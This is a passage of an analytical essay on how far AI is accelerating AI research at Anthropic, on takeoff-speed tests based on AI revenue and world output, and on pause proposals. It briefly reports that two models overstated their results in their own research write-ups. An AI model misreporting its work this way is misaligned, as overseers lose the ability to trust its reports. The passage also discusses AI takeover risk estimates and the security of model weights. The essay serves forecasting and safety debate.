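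Outsiders can do little to check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

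Readers therefore have to decide how far they trust METR. This matters more for the 80% figure, which rests mostly on METR's word, than for the doubling, which is supported by a published graph. METR did disclose several awkward facts, including that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, and that one member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also admitted that it might lose access in future for criticising the redactions. These disclosures are some reassurance about METR's honesty, but it could still have misread ambiguous data.

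### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

To improve its models twice as fast, a company needs researchers who work much more than twice as fast. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) illustrates this with the atomic bomb. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would still have had to wait for everything else the project needed.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) tries to estimate how large the labour uplift must be in three steps, each with its own assumption. Cotra now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

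The first step separates algorithms from chips. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates (on a logarithmic scale) add up:

growth in effective compute = growth from algorithms + growth from training compute

Cotra assumes training compute kept growing at its old pace, so better algorithms had to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, three times as much as before. If algorithms had instead contributed two units to compute's one, doubling the total from three to six would require five units from algorithms, 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra gets the same range, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because both the doubling and AI's share of it are uncertain.

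The second step separates researchers from experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs, and assumes that labour and the compute for experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI speeds up only the labour, then doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This step does most of the work in the argument, and the equal weighting is a convenient guess. The answer changes a lot if it is wrong:

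| Algorithms improve | Labour has ⅔ of the weight | Equal weight | Labour has ⅓ of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 2.8× labour | 4× labour | 8× labour |
| 3 times as fast | 5.2× labour | 9× labour | 27× labour |

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. The uplift has to keep growing to sustain a doubled pace, so after several months it must be larger than when the acceleration began. Cotra puts the uplift at about tenfold today, and calls the figure very uncertain.

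Tenfold here means that researchers get ten days' work done in each day. That is a bigger gain than turning every researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same uplift as fourfold if Anthropic wouldn't mind losing all its AI assistance in exchange for staff who did everything, meetings included, four times as fast. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even fourfold, and said that believing it had would radically shorten their timelines.

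#### Twelvefold, by emoji

In informal Slack polls using emoji reactions, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is higher than Cotra's figure of ten. Brinsa rightly objects that feeling twelve times as productive is weak evidence of how quickly the company can build a better model. The poll result is comparable to Cotra's figure, which is also about labour, rather than to METR's figure of two, which is about the models.

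Cotra was struck by how well ten and twelve agreed. The agreement is some evidence for these figures, because Cotra didn't start from the polls, but it isn't strong evidence, since substantially more or less than ten would also have been plausible and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised similar evidence in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey in the report showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging this sort of thing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

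Anthropic also has a cruder measure of productivity, the number of lines of code each engineer adds per day. By the second quarter of 2026, this was about eight times as high as before. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### Whole research projects

Tests of whether AI can do research by itself gave much less impressive results, though one might expect it to manage some if it were really doing ten times the work of Anthropic's researchers.

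In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently found and the models hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

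Kirgis and colleagues had run a similar test in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the agents failed in the same way as in Epoch AI's test. They could build and run things, but misjudged what was worth building or what the results showed.

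METR reached a similar conclusion from a much larger set of tasks in its next publication, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which came out on November 20. METR is known for its "time horizon" graph, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. In the original graph, that length had doubled every four months, or grown eightfold in a year. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring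 philosophical arguments.

The difference plausibly comes from how developers train models. They have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program checks the answers. Nobody has a program that can check whether a research direction was a good choice, and finding out may take months. So the important unknown is how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research.

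#### How both results can be true

METR's assessment measured people working with AI, while the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues measured AI working alone. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's staff were also using unreleased models, which may be better than the ones tested.

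Still, the tests give some reason to doubt the tenfold estimate. Suppose AI did all of a researcher's engineering instantly and nothing else. If the researcher used to spend a third of the week deciding what to try and interpreting the results, that work would take just as long, so AI could at most triple the researcher's speed. A tenfold speedup would require that only a tenth of the week had gone to work other than engineering, which sounds low for a research scientist.

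AI may also help with some of the thinking. Or an hour of human thought may now achieve more, because a researcher who can easily test twenty ideas doesn't need to be so good at guessing which one will work. The researcher who told METR about skipped experiments was describing something like this. If that is the explanation, AI's weak judgement slows progress less than it seems to, at least until the company runs short of chips for the experiments.

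### Acceleration below the bar for AGI

If METR is roughly right, models that can't design one useful test have already changed how quickly their successors are developed. Few people would say such a model has reached human level at all cognitive tasks. It fails Hassabis's definition of AGI and probably Chollet's, and it is nowhere near the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have to outdo the world's best human researchers.

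Christiano had predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. AI that doubles the pace of progress while humans still direct the work is a fair example of mediocre. Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to a reactor that suddenly goes critical, and METR's findings don't rule out a sudden jump later. But if one is coming, the approach to it has been visible, at least from inside the company.

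Davidson's model from 2023 suggests how far along that approach might be. Run backwards, its formula for the speed-up from partial automation gives a low and a high figure for the share of tasks that a particular uplift implies:

| Labour uplift | Share of research tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 37% to 75% |
| 10 times | 54% to 90% |

Davidson guessed that AI might be doing 40% of AI research tasks when it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, which is where takeoff starts in his model. Cotra's tenfold estimate would put Anthropic past that point, and a fourfold estimate would put it nearby. This comparison combines rough estimates and covers only one company, but it helps explain why people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether takeoff has started. It hasn't if you count from AGI, as Bostrom does, but it may well have if you count from Davidson's 20%.

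The same ambiguity affects companies' safety rules. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for arguing that its models were safe because they couldn't automate research, without considering that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's July 2026 scaling policy has a threshold for that case. Whether or not its AI counts as AGI, the company meets the threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI doing research is a plausible cause.

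In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's findings, Cotra thought it already had. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the company's mid-July models carried little risk of catastrophe but might plausibly have already crossed its early warning threshold. If so, the public learned of it almost four months late.

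Narayanan, who doubts that AI can transform the world quickly, had said he would change much of his position if AI turned out to be doing the work of team leaders inside the companies. METR didn't find that. Byrnes can also still hold that language models lack whatever would make an AI truly dangerous, since a tool can multiply its users' work without being able to replace them. But unless the acceleration is an artifact of the benchmarks, both have to accept that today's models affect how soon the next kind of AI arrives.

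### How forecasts changed

The size of the effect surprised people who follow AI closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Only the others' surprise surprised Mowshowitz, because Anthropic had given a figure of at least 1.5 in the documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model six weeks earlier.

The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts in April and August. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines in the group and gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues replaced those forecasts on November 10. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That matches an 80% share of a doubling if the shares multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). It put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027, the project's scenario of very rapid progress. Even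 under the most aggressive version of the project's August model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

All of the update's authors now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They had used several methods:

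| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rate at which each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift | July or December 2027 |
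| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming a software-only intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the project's own model that match a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most rely on data from one company, Anthropic, and on either METR's interpretation of that data or the staff's opinions of their own productivity. If Anthropic's acceleration is partly a one-off jump, several of these dates are too early for the same reason. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and nearly all of that research is automated by the end of the year. This agrees with the table but uses the same kind of automation data as the third row.

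Some of the methods may be too cautious. The first three would give earlier dates if they accounted for automation speeding up further automation. The method in the last row accounts for this and gives the earliest date, but it relies on the small fraction of simulated futures in which the model didn't go wrong. In the typical one of these, AI could already match a median researcher's taste in September 2026. Epoch AI's test and METR's update don't settle whether real models could do that, because inventing a training method or designing a useful evaluation takes more than picking the next experiment. When the project kept only the runs in which AI's effect was 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, the date moved later, because the effect had been growing even more steeply in most of the other runs.

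Cotra concluded from her own estimate that if faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research again, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. That depends on whether the gains from better software outpace the growing difficulty of finding them, and two data points, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, can't establish that they do.

Others changed their minds too, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. His reasons were METR's report and AI's rapid progress in subjects where a program can check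 the answers. METR's November 20 update left open how relevant that progress is to other areas.

Christiano's forecast is the most striking, because in 2018 he thought a slow takeoff about twice as likely as a fast one. In November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano also told Patel that AI might take over within six to twelve months. Such a timeline would leave too little time for a four-year doubling of world output. Unless superintelligence then took years to affect the economy, this would be a fast takeoff by the test Christiano proposed in 2018. His argument that weaker AI would come first has held up quite well so far, but the weaker AI may be transforming AI research without having had time to transform anything else.

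#### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Not everyone moved so far. Ege Erdil, who stressed broad automation over automated research in his work on explosive growth, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% in a debate that Patel published on November 27. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil also gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about how much research labour can achieve without more of the other inputs. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find better algorithms fast enough to keep progress accelerating on a limited supply of chips. Erdil has argued for years that AI progress comes largely from growth in compute, and that the need for experiments and real-world data would hold back even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers. On Erdil's view, AI can take over more and more research tasks, but each newly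 automated task speeds up progress less than the one before.

The doubling at Anthropic fits both positions. Some economists had told Davidson that extra thinking could make progress at most two or three times as fast. If they were right, Anthropic already has much of the speed-up it will ever get from research labour, and further automation will add less than the people who extended the trend expect. If Kokotajlo is right, the pace should pass three times the old rate during 2027 and keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, among other parts.

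## 2026: How far AI has changed the economy and the world

By METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by late 2026 as before, and AI probably caused most of the speedup. Christiano's two tests measure effects beyond a single company, in what customers pay for AI and how fast world output grows. When he proposed the revenue test in 2023, he guessed that general AI systems were earning around $1 billion a year. They now earn more than a hundred times that, though sales growth slowed sharply in the autumn.

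### What AI developers earn

AI companies usually describe their size by a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $4 billion in a month has a run rate of $48 billion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, added up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to earn most of the money in advanced AI:

| Date | OpenAI and Anthropic combined |
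|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion |

Christiano expected the step from $1 billion to $10 billion to take two or three years. It took about two, and the next tenfold step took less than a year and a half.

Later reports bring the total to about $124 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's run rate at about $74 billion in October, according to *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

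Most other developers are much smaller. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In a database of 34 AI start-ups described in MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*, those two account for about 89% of sales. You and Bye also cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market, with double counting removed, was approaching $200 billion in August. So $124 billion and $200 billion are reasonable low and high figures for late 2026.

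Neither figure is precise. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI records only the $80 it receives. OpenAI also declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) writes that the run rate combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products.

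Revenue is also weaker evidence of usefulness when investors cover some of the costs. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than the $12.5 billion of quarterly revenue implied by a $50 billion annual run rate. Nobody knows how much its customers would buy at prices that covered all its costs. Anthropic is in a better position, with $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing, according to Huxiu.

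#### The autumn slowdown

Anthropic earned $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. But Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that monthly sales barely rose between July and September.

Sales can rise sharply from one quarter to the next even if monthly growth has slowed. Suppose Anthropic's monthly sales were $2.8 billion, $3.8 billion and $5 billion in the second quarter, then $5.5 billion, $5.6 billion and $5.7 billion in the third. These monthly figures are invented, but they add up to the real quarterly ones. The quarterly total rose by 45%, mostly because sales climbed steeply during the second quarter, even though they grew only about 2% a month within the third.

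SemiAnalysis's October figure is a bit more encouraging, at 14% above the $65 billion reported for the end of July. Anthropic still expected to reach $110 billion by the end of the year, which would require growth of nearly 50% in under three months. OpenAI grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, but its run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target.

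You and Bye had wondered in August whether this would happen. ChatGPT and GPT-4 helped OpenAI's revenue grow more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have produced a similar burst after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, AI revenue grows in spurts, each starting when models become good enough for some new kind of work. Nobody knows how many spurts are left, and we can't tell from a couple of flat months whether only the latest one has ended or there will be no more.

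### Why chip sales don't belong in the total

Anthropic earns $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spends on computing, so about 59 cents of each dollar a customer pays it goes to computing. A cloud company may receive that money and spend some of it on Nvidia's chips. Adding up the three companies' revenue would then count part of the customer's dollar three times.

Other published totals are much larger. AlgeriaTech's *Two Companies, $44 Billion, and the Future of Enterprise AI* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide AI spending would reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, 44% more than in 2025. That total includes hardware, so it mostly measures spending on building AI capacity rather than on using AI.

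Building data centres raises output whether or not the AI inside them turns out to be useful. But its contribution to growth depends on the increase in spending, which Gartner forecasts at about $770 billion. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so even if the whole increase were new output, it would add less than one percentage point to growth.

Investment mainly shows what investors expect. In Patel's podcast interview with a chip analyst, *Dylan Patel* (2026), the two discussed more than $10 trillion of AI capital spending by the end of the decade. Christiano had said in 2021 that a sudden trillion-dollar leap in spending would support Yudkowsky's view. Spending has since grown enormously, but over several years and alongside revenue, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

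### Productivity and jobs

AI should have raised productivity most in programming, but even there estimates vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares two. A METR study from February found that AI made programmers between 4% and 20% faster, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold on average. Kokotajlo's estimate for programmers at AI companies in August was twofold.

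The difference matters less for world output than it might seem. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, puts information technology at 1% of the economy. If AI made everyone in the sector 20% faster, the same work would need a sixth less labour, freeing about 0.17% of world output for other uses. Making them four times as fast would free 0.75%, or 3.75% if the sector is 5% of the economy. These are one-off gains, unless cheaper software leads people to use far more of it.

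Employment figures could also miss a large change, because someone who loses one task to AI may spend the time on another and keep the same job. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) includes the question of whether AI will destroy millions of jobs, and in November 2026 people could still argue either side.

### Applying the revenue test

At $200 billion a year, AI has covered 4.3 of the six tenfold steps on Christiano's scale from $10 million to $10 trillion, which leaves 1.7. If a fast takeoff was equally likely to begin at any step, the lack of an explosion so far multiplies the odds of a slow one by 6 ÷ 1.7, or about 3.5. Odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a slow takeoff would rise to 7 to 1, and the chance of a fast takeoff would fall from 33% to 12%.

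The result depends on where the scale starts and ends:

| Range of the scale | Chance of fast takeoff at $124 billion | At $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 14% | 12% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 17% | 16% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion, as Byrnes's objection implies | 19% | 18% |

Accounting differences hardly affect the test's result, since adding $76 billion moves it by only a point or two. A flat autumn hardly affects it either. Byrnes's objection matters more, but even his version of the test now shows a clear shift from the original 33%, which it didn't in 2023.

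Christiano had also thought that the AI of 2023 could eventually earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without any improvement. Revenue is now above that range, so by his estimate, some of it must come from better models. Even so, a very successful ordinary technology might also earn $200 billion.

### Applying the output test

For world output to double in four years, it would have to grow 19% a year, compared with 3 or 4% recently. In the first year alone, the world would have to produce roughly $16 trillion more than it otherwise would, about 80 times the annual revenue of the generative AI market.

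AI revenue can overstate or understate the extra output AI produces. A law firm that pays $1 million for AI and cuts its wage bill by $1 million adds to AI revenue but produces no more than before, so total output doesn't rise, at least until the people who left find other work. A small business that gets $10,000 worth of help from a $200 subscription gains far more than the AI company earns. But revenue would have to understate output enormously to hide a gap of 80 to 1.

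You and Bye use a naive extrapolation to show how long the gap could last. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it means that either AI revenue growth slows a great deal within six years or AI reshapes the economy.

The output test has a deadline as well, because the four-year doubling has to finish before the first one-year doubling starts. If output grows by 3% a year up to the end of 2026, the growth needed afterwards is:

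| First year in which output doubles | Growth needed beforehand for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% in 2027 |
| 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

The first row is close to impossible, since 83% is already nearly a one-year doubling. Even the second row would require unprecedented growth to begin within weeks.

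### When the two tests disagree

The revenue test therefore favours a slow takeoff, but if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and output then doubles within a year, the takeoff will be fast by the output test. This is an inference from the two tests, not a claim by Christiano, who devised both. In 2023 there was little reason to expect them to conflict, because AI revenue seemed likely to have years to grow from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions before superintelligence arrived.

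In a discussion of o3, one commenter on an AI safety forum argued that impressive AI progress can make a fast takeoff *more* likely, although people on social media were treating it as the start of a slow one. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires companies to use powerful AI widely enough, and for long enough, to double the economy before superintelligence arrives, and they won't have time if superintelligence is only a few years away. Another commenter used Nvidia's share price as a rough proxy for the wealth AI was creating and concluded that the outcome was borderline, while admitting that the measure was wrong. That commenter also doubted that anyone would finish collecting the output data before the economy had changed too much for the figures to be meaningful.

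The size of the conflict shows up in forecasts for the next year. Suppose revenue triples from $200 billion. It would cover 0.48 of the 1.7 steps left below $10 trillion, so on the revenue test's assumptions, the chance that explosive growth begins during that year is

12.4% × 0.48 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 3.5%

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. Superintelligence is not the same as explosive growth, but if it quickly led to explosive growth, raising the chance of that growth from 3.5% to one in three would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 14. The entire rise in revenue from $10 million to $200 billion has lowered those odds by a factor of only 3.5. Anyone who shares Christiano's forecast must therefore think that developments inside AI companies are much stronger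 evidence than their sales.

People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive should therefore expect different results from the output test. Kokotajlo expects it in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would take about three and a half years to grow from $200 billion to $10 trillion, so if Kokotajlo is right, revenue from weaker AI would still be far below $10 trillion when superintelligence arrives. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves plenty of time for output to double over four years first.

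A takeoff could count as slow under Christiano's test even if superintelligence arrived in 2027. Governments might keep superintelligence out of most of the economy, so that output grew by 19% a year through 2030 and then doubled in 2031. Superintelligence, rather than the weaker AI that Christiano had in mind, would have produced that growth, so the result would not show whether anyone had time to learn from weaker systems.

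### Why sales slowed while research sped up

Some of the slowdown has ordinary causes. Huxiu lists competition from OpenAI's July model, cheap Chinese models, and two big Anthropic customers, Meta and Microsoft, choosing to use their own tools more. OpenAI insiders partly blamed its slowdown on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Competition can shift sales between companies or lower prices without reducing AI use, so the two companies' sales may understate how fast use is growing.

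#### Customers and experiments share the same chips

An AI company can use a chip to serve customers or to run experiments. Patel's interview with the chip analyst describes computing power moving from serving customers to research and training as AI gets closer to improving itself. That shift alone could slow sales growth.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula like Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight than research compute (0.55 to 0.45). If AI multiplies only the labour, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, but if the company also doubles its research compute, it takes only twice as much. Faster researchers also have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute would cut AI's share of the acceleration from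 METR's 80% to less than half.

Taking chips away from customers might explain part of Anthropic's slowdown, but it fits OpenAI badly. A company that did this would be turning business down or raising prices, but insiders told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI's customers hadn't increased their spending.

#### Slow adoption or limited ability

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the economy to lag behind the technology, as it did with electricity. Lee and Thompson describe the same view in the dispute over selling chips to China, where people who see AI as a normal technology think infrastructure and adoption matter more than having the best model. You and Bye also think adoption has some way to go, and argue that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

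In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejected slow adoption as an excuse for low revenue. Companies routinely hire people, even though they can't easily tell who is good and a bad choice is expensive. An AI worker already known to be good could be copied at will, so it should spread through the economy more easily than human staff do. The world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so if AI could do their jobs, Patel argued, companies would be paying trillions for it. He exaggerated when he said revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, since $30 billion is about three orders of magnitude below $30 trillion. By late 2026 the gap was closer to two orders of magnitude, though even a gap of that size needs explaining.

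Newer evidence suggests that ability is a large part of the explanation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI, this means that a model rated by benchmarks as able to do a task that takes a person 33 hours can do about one hour of real work. The gap was also growing. These figures could understate progress, because staff may give better models messier jobs, much as the bugs left on GitHub are the ones AI can't fix. Even so, both companies know how to use AI and want to, so slow adoption is a poor explanation for the gap.

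GPT-6.2 supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (*AI #197*, 2026) judged it more intelligent but less useful in many respects, and OpenAI's sales stopped growing. If companies had been steadily catching up with what earlier models could already do, one disappointing release shouldn't have affected sales so much. This is only modest evidence, because some customers presumably went to Google or Anthropic instead.

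If slow adoption is holding back growth, today's models are already good enough to drive years of it, and takeoff could be gradual even if research stalled. If the models aren't capable enough, growth has to wait for better AI. Patel thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because researchers can measure so much of it, for instance by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He expects automated research to eventually make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. AI would then go from being worse than people at most work to being better at nearly all of it before economic growth had changed much.

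### Changes that output doesn't record

The biggest visible change outside the AI industry is in mathematics. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. A year earlier, Byrnes had used such a proof as an example of an idea that nobody could find despite a $1 million prize. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The prize is about a hundred-millionth of world output, and the proof will not show up directly in growth statistics, though its methods may turn out to be useful.

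AI could affect security sooner. In early December, three US agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They were responding to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz warned that AI would keep cracking things nobody had thought to worry about. If the world has to replace much of its encryption quickly, that work will count as economic output, so the new danger may slightly raise measured growth.

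Physical technology has changed much less. Erdil thinks it worth predicting that by next year AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Cotra's measure, years of progress in physical technology per calendar year, is presumably still close to one.

Whether pre-AGI systems have reshaped the world therefore depends on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Late 2026 | Reshaped? |
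|---|---|---|
| World output | Growth of 3 or 4% a year, where a four-year doubling needs 19% | No |
| AI revenue | $124 billion to $200 billion a year, at most about 0.2% of world output | No, though it is a major industry |
| Physical technology | Robots still slower than people at simple household tasks | No |
| Mathematics | AI solves famous problems that had defeated people for generations | Yes |
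| AI research | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic | Probably, at one company |

Christiano's case against AGI as a target assumed that weaker AI would transform the world first, and he measured that transformation by its effect on the economy. By that measure, it hasn't happened. The last row complicates this comparison because AI research is a tiny part of the economy, but its progress determines how long the other rows have left to change before AGI.

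## Late 2026: What forecasters now say should be done

By late 2026 AI had sped up research at Anthropic but had barely changed the world economy. People who want to reduce AI risk have to decide whether the research speedup is enough to act on. Their advice ranges from an immediate pause to no pause. Most of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve once it does the research, and how long people will need to learn to control it.

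### Pausing until the secrets are safe

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He told Patel this in November, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, whose board he recently joined. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed.

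He argues that a company must secure its weights and methods before an intelligence explosion starts, so that it keeps the option to slow down. If the company sees its AI going wrong in the middle of the explosion, it will want to stop, but if China has stolen the weights or the methods, stopping just lets someone else finish.

This advice makes most sense if takeoff is fast and comes mainly from software, because a thief could then gain most of a company's lead in an afternoon by copying its model. If progress depended on years of building chip factories, a stolen model would be less useful, and companies could improve their security gradually.

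Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Security good enough to stop a determined government could take years, and Chinese companies would keep working in the meantime. Christiano's theft argument partly answers this, since an improvement that China can steal adds little to America's lead. But it doesn't address what Chinese researchers would discover by themselves during the pause.

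### Pausing first and negotiating second

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down a lot, after which they want governments to reach an international agreement. They expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that American companies pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that they are serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

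In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also argues for slowing AI development, but not stopping it. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying models for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. The two disagree about this more than about takeoff speed. If the lead is one year, American companies can do six extra months of necessary safety work and stay ahead. But if the work takes five years, they can't stay ahead while doing it, however well they coordinate with each other, and only an agreement that includes China will give them enough time.

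An industry-wide pause also needs somebody to go first. Anthropic objects that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) responds that a company could announce that it has stopped capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start training again if nobody follows. This limits what the company can lose, but it would still have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and its managers would be under commercial pressure to decide that they weren't.

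Other people worry that a pause would never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this unlikely, because people won't forget about such a valuable technology. Grace compares the worry to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. The comparison will only persuade people who already think AI puts us in urgent danger.

### Too early to pause

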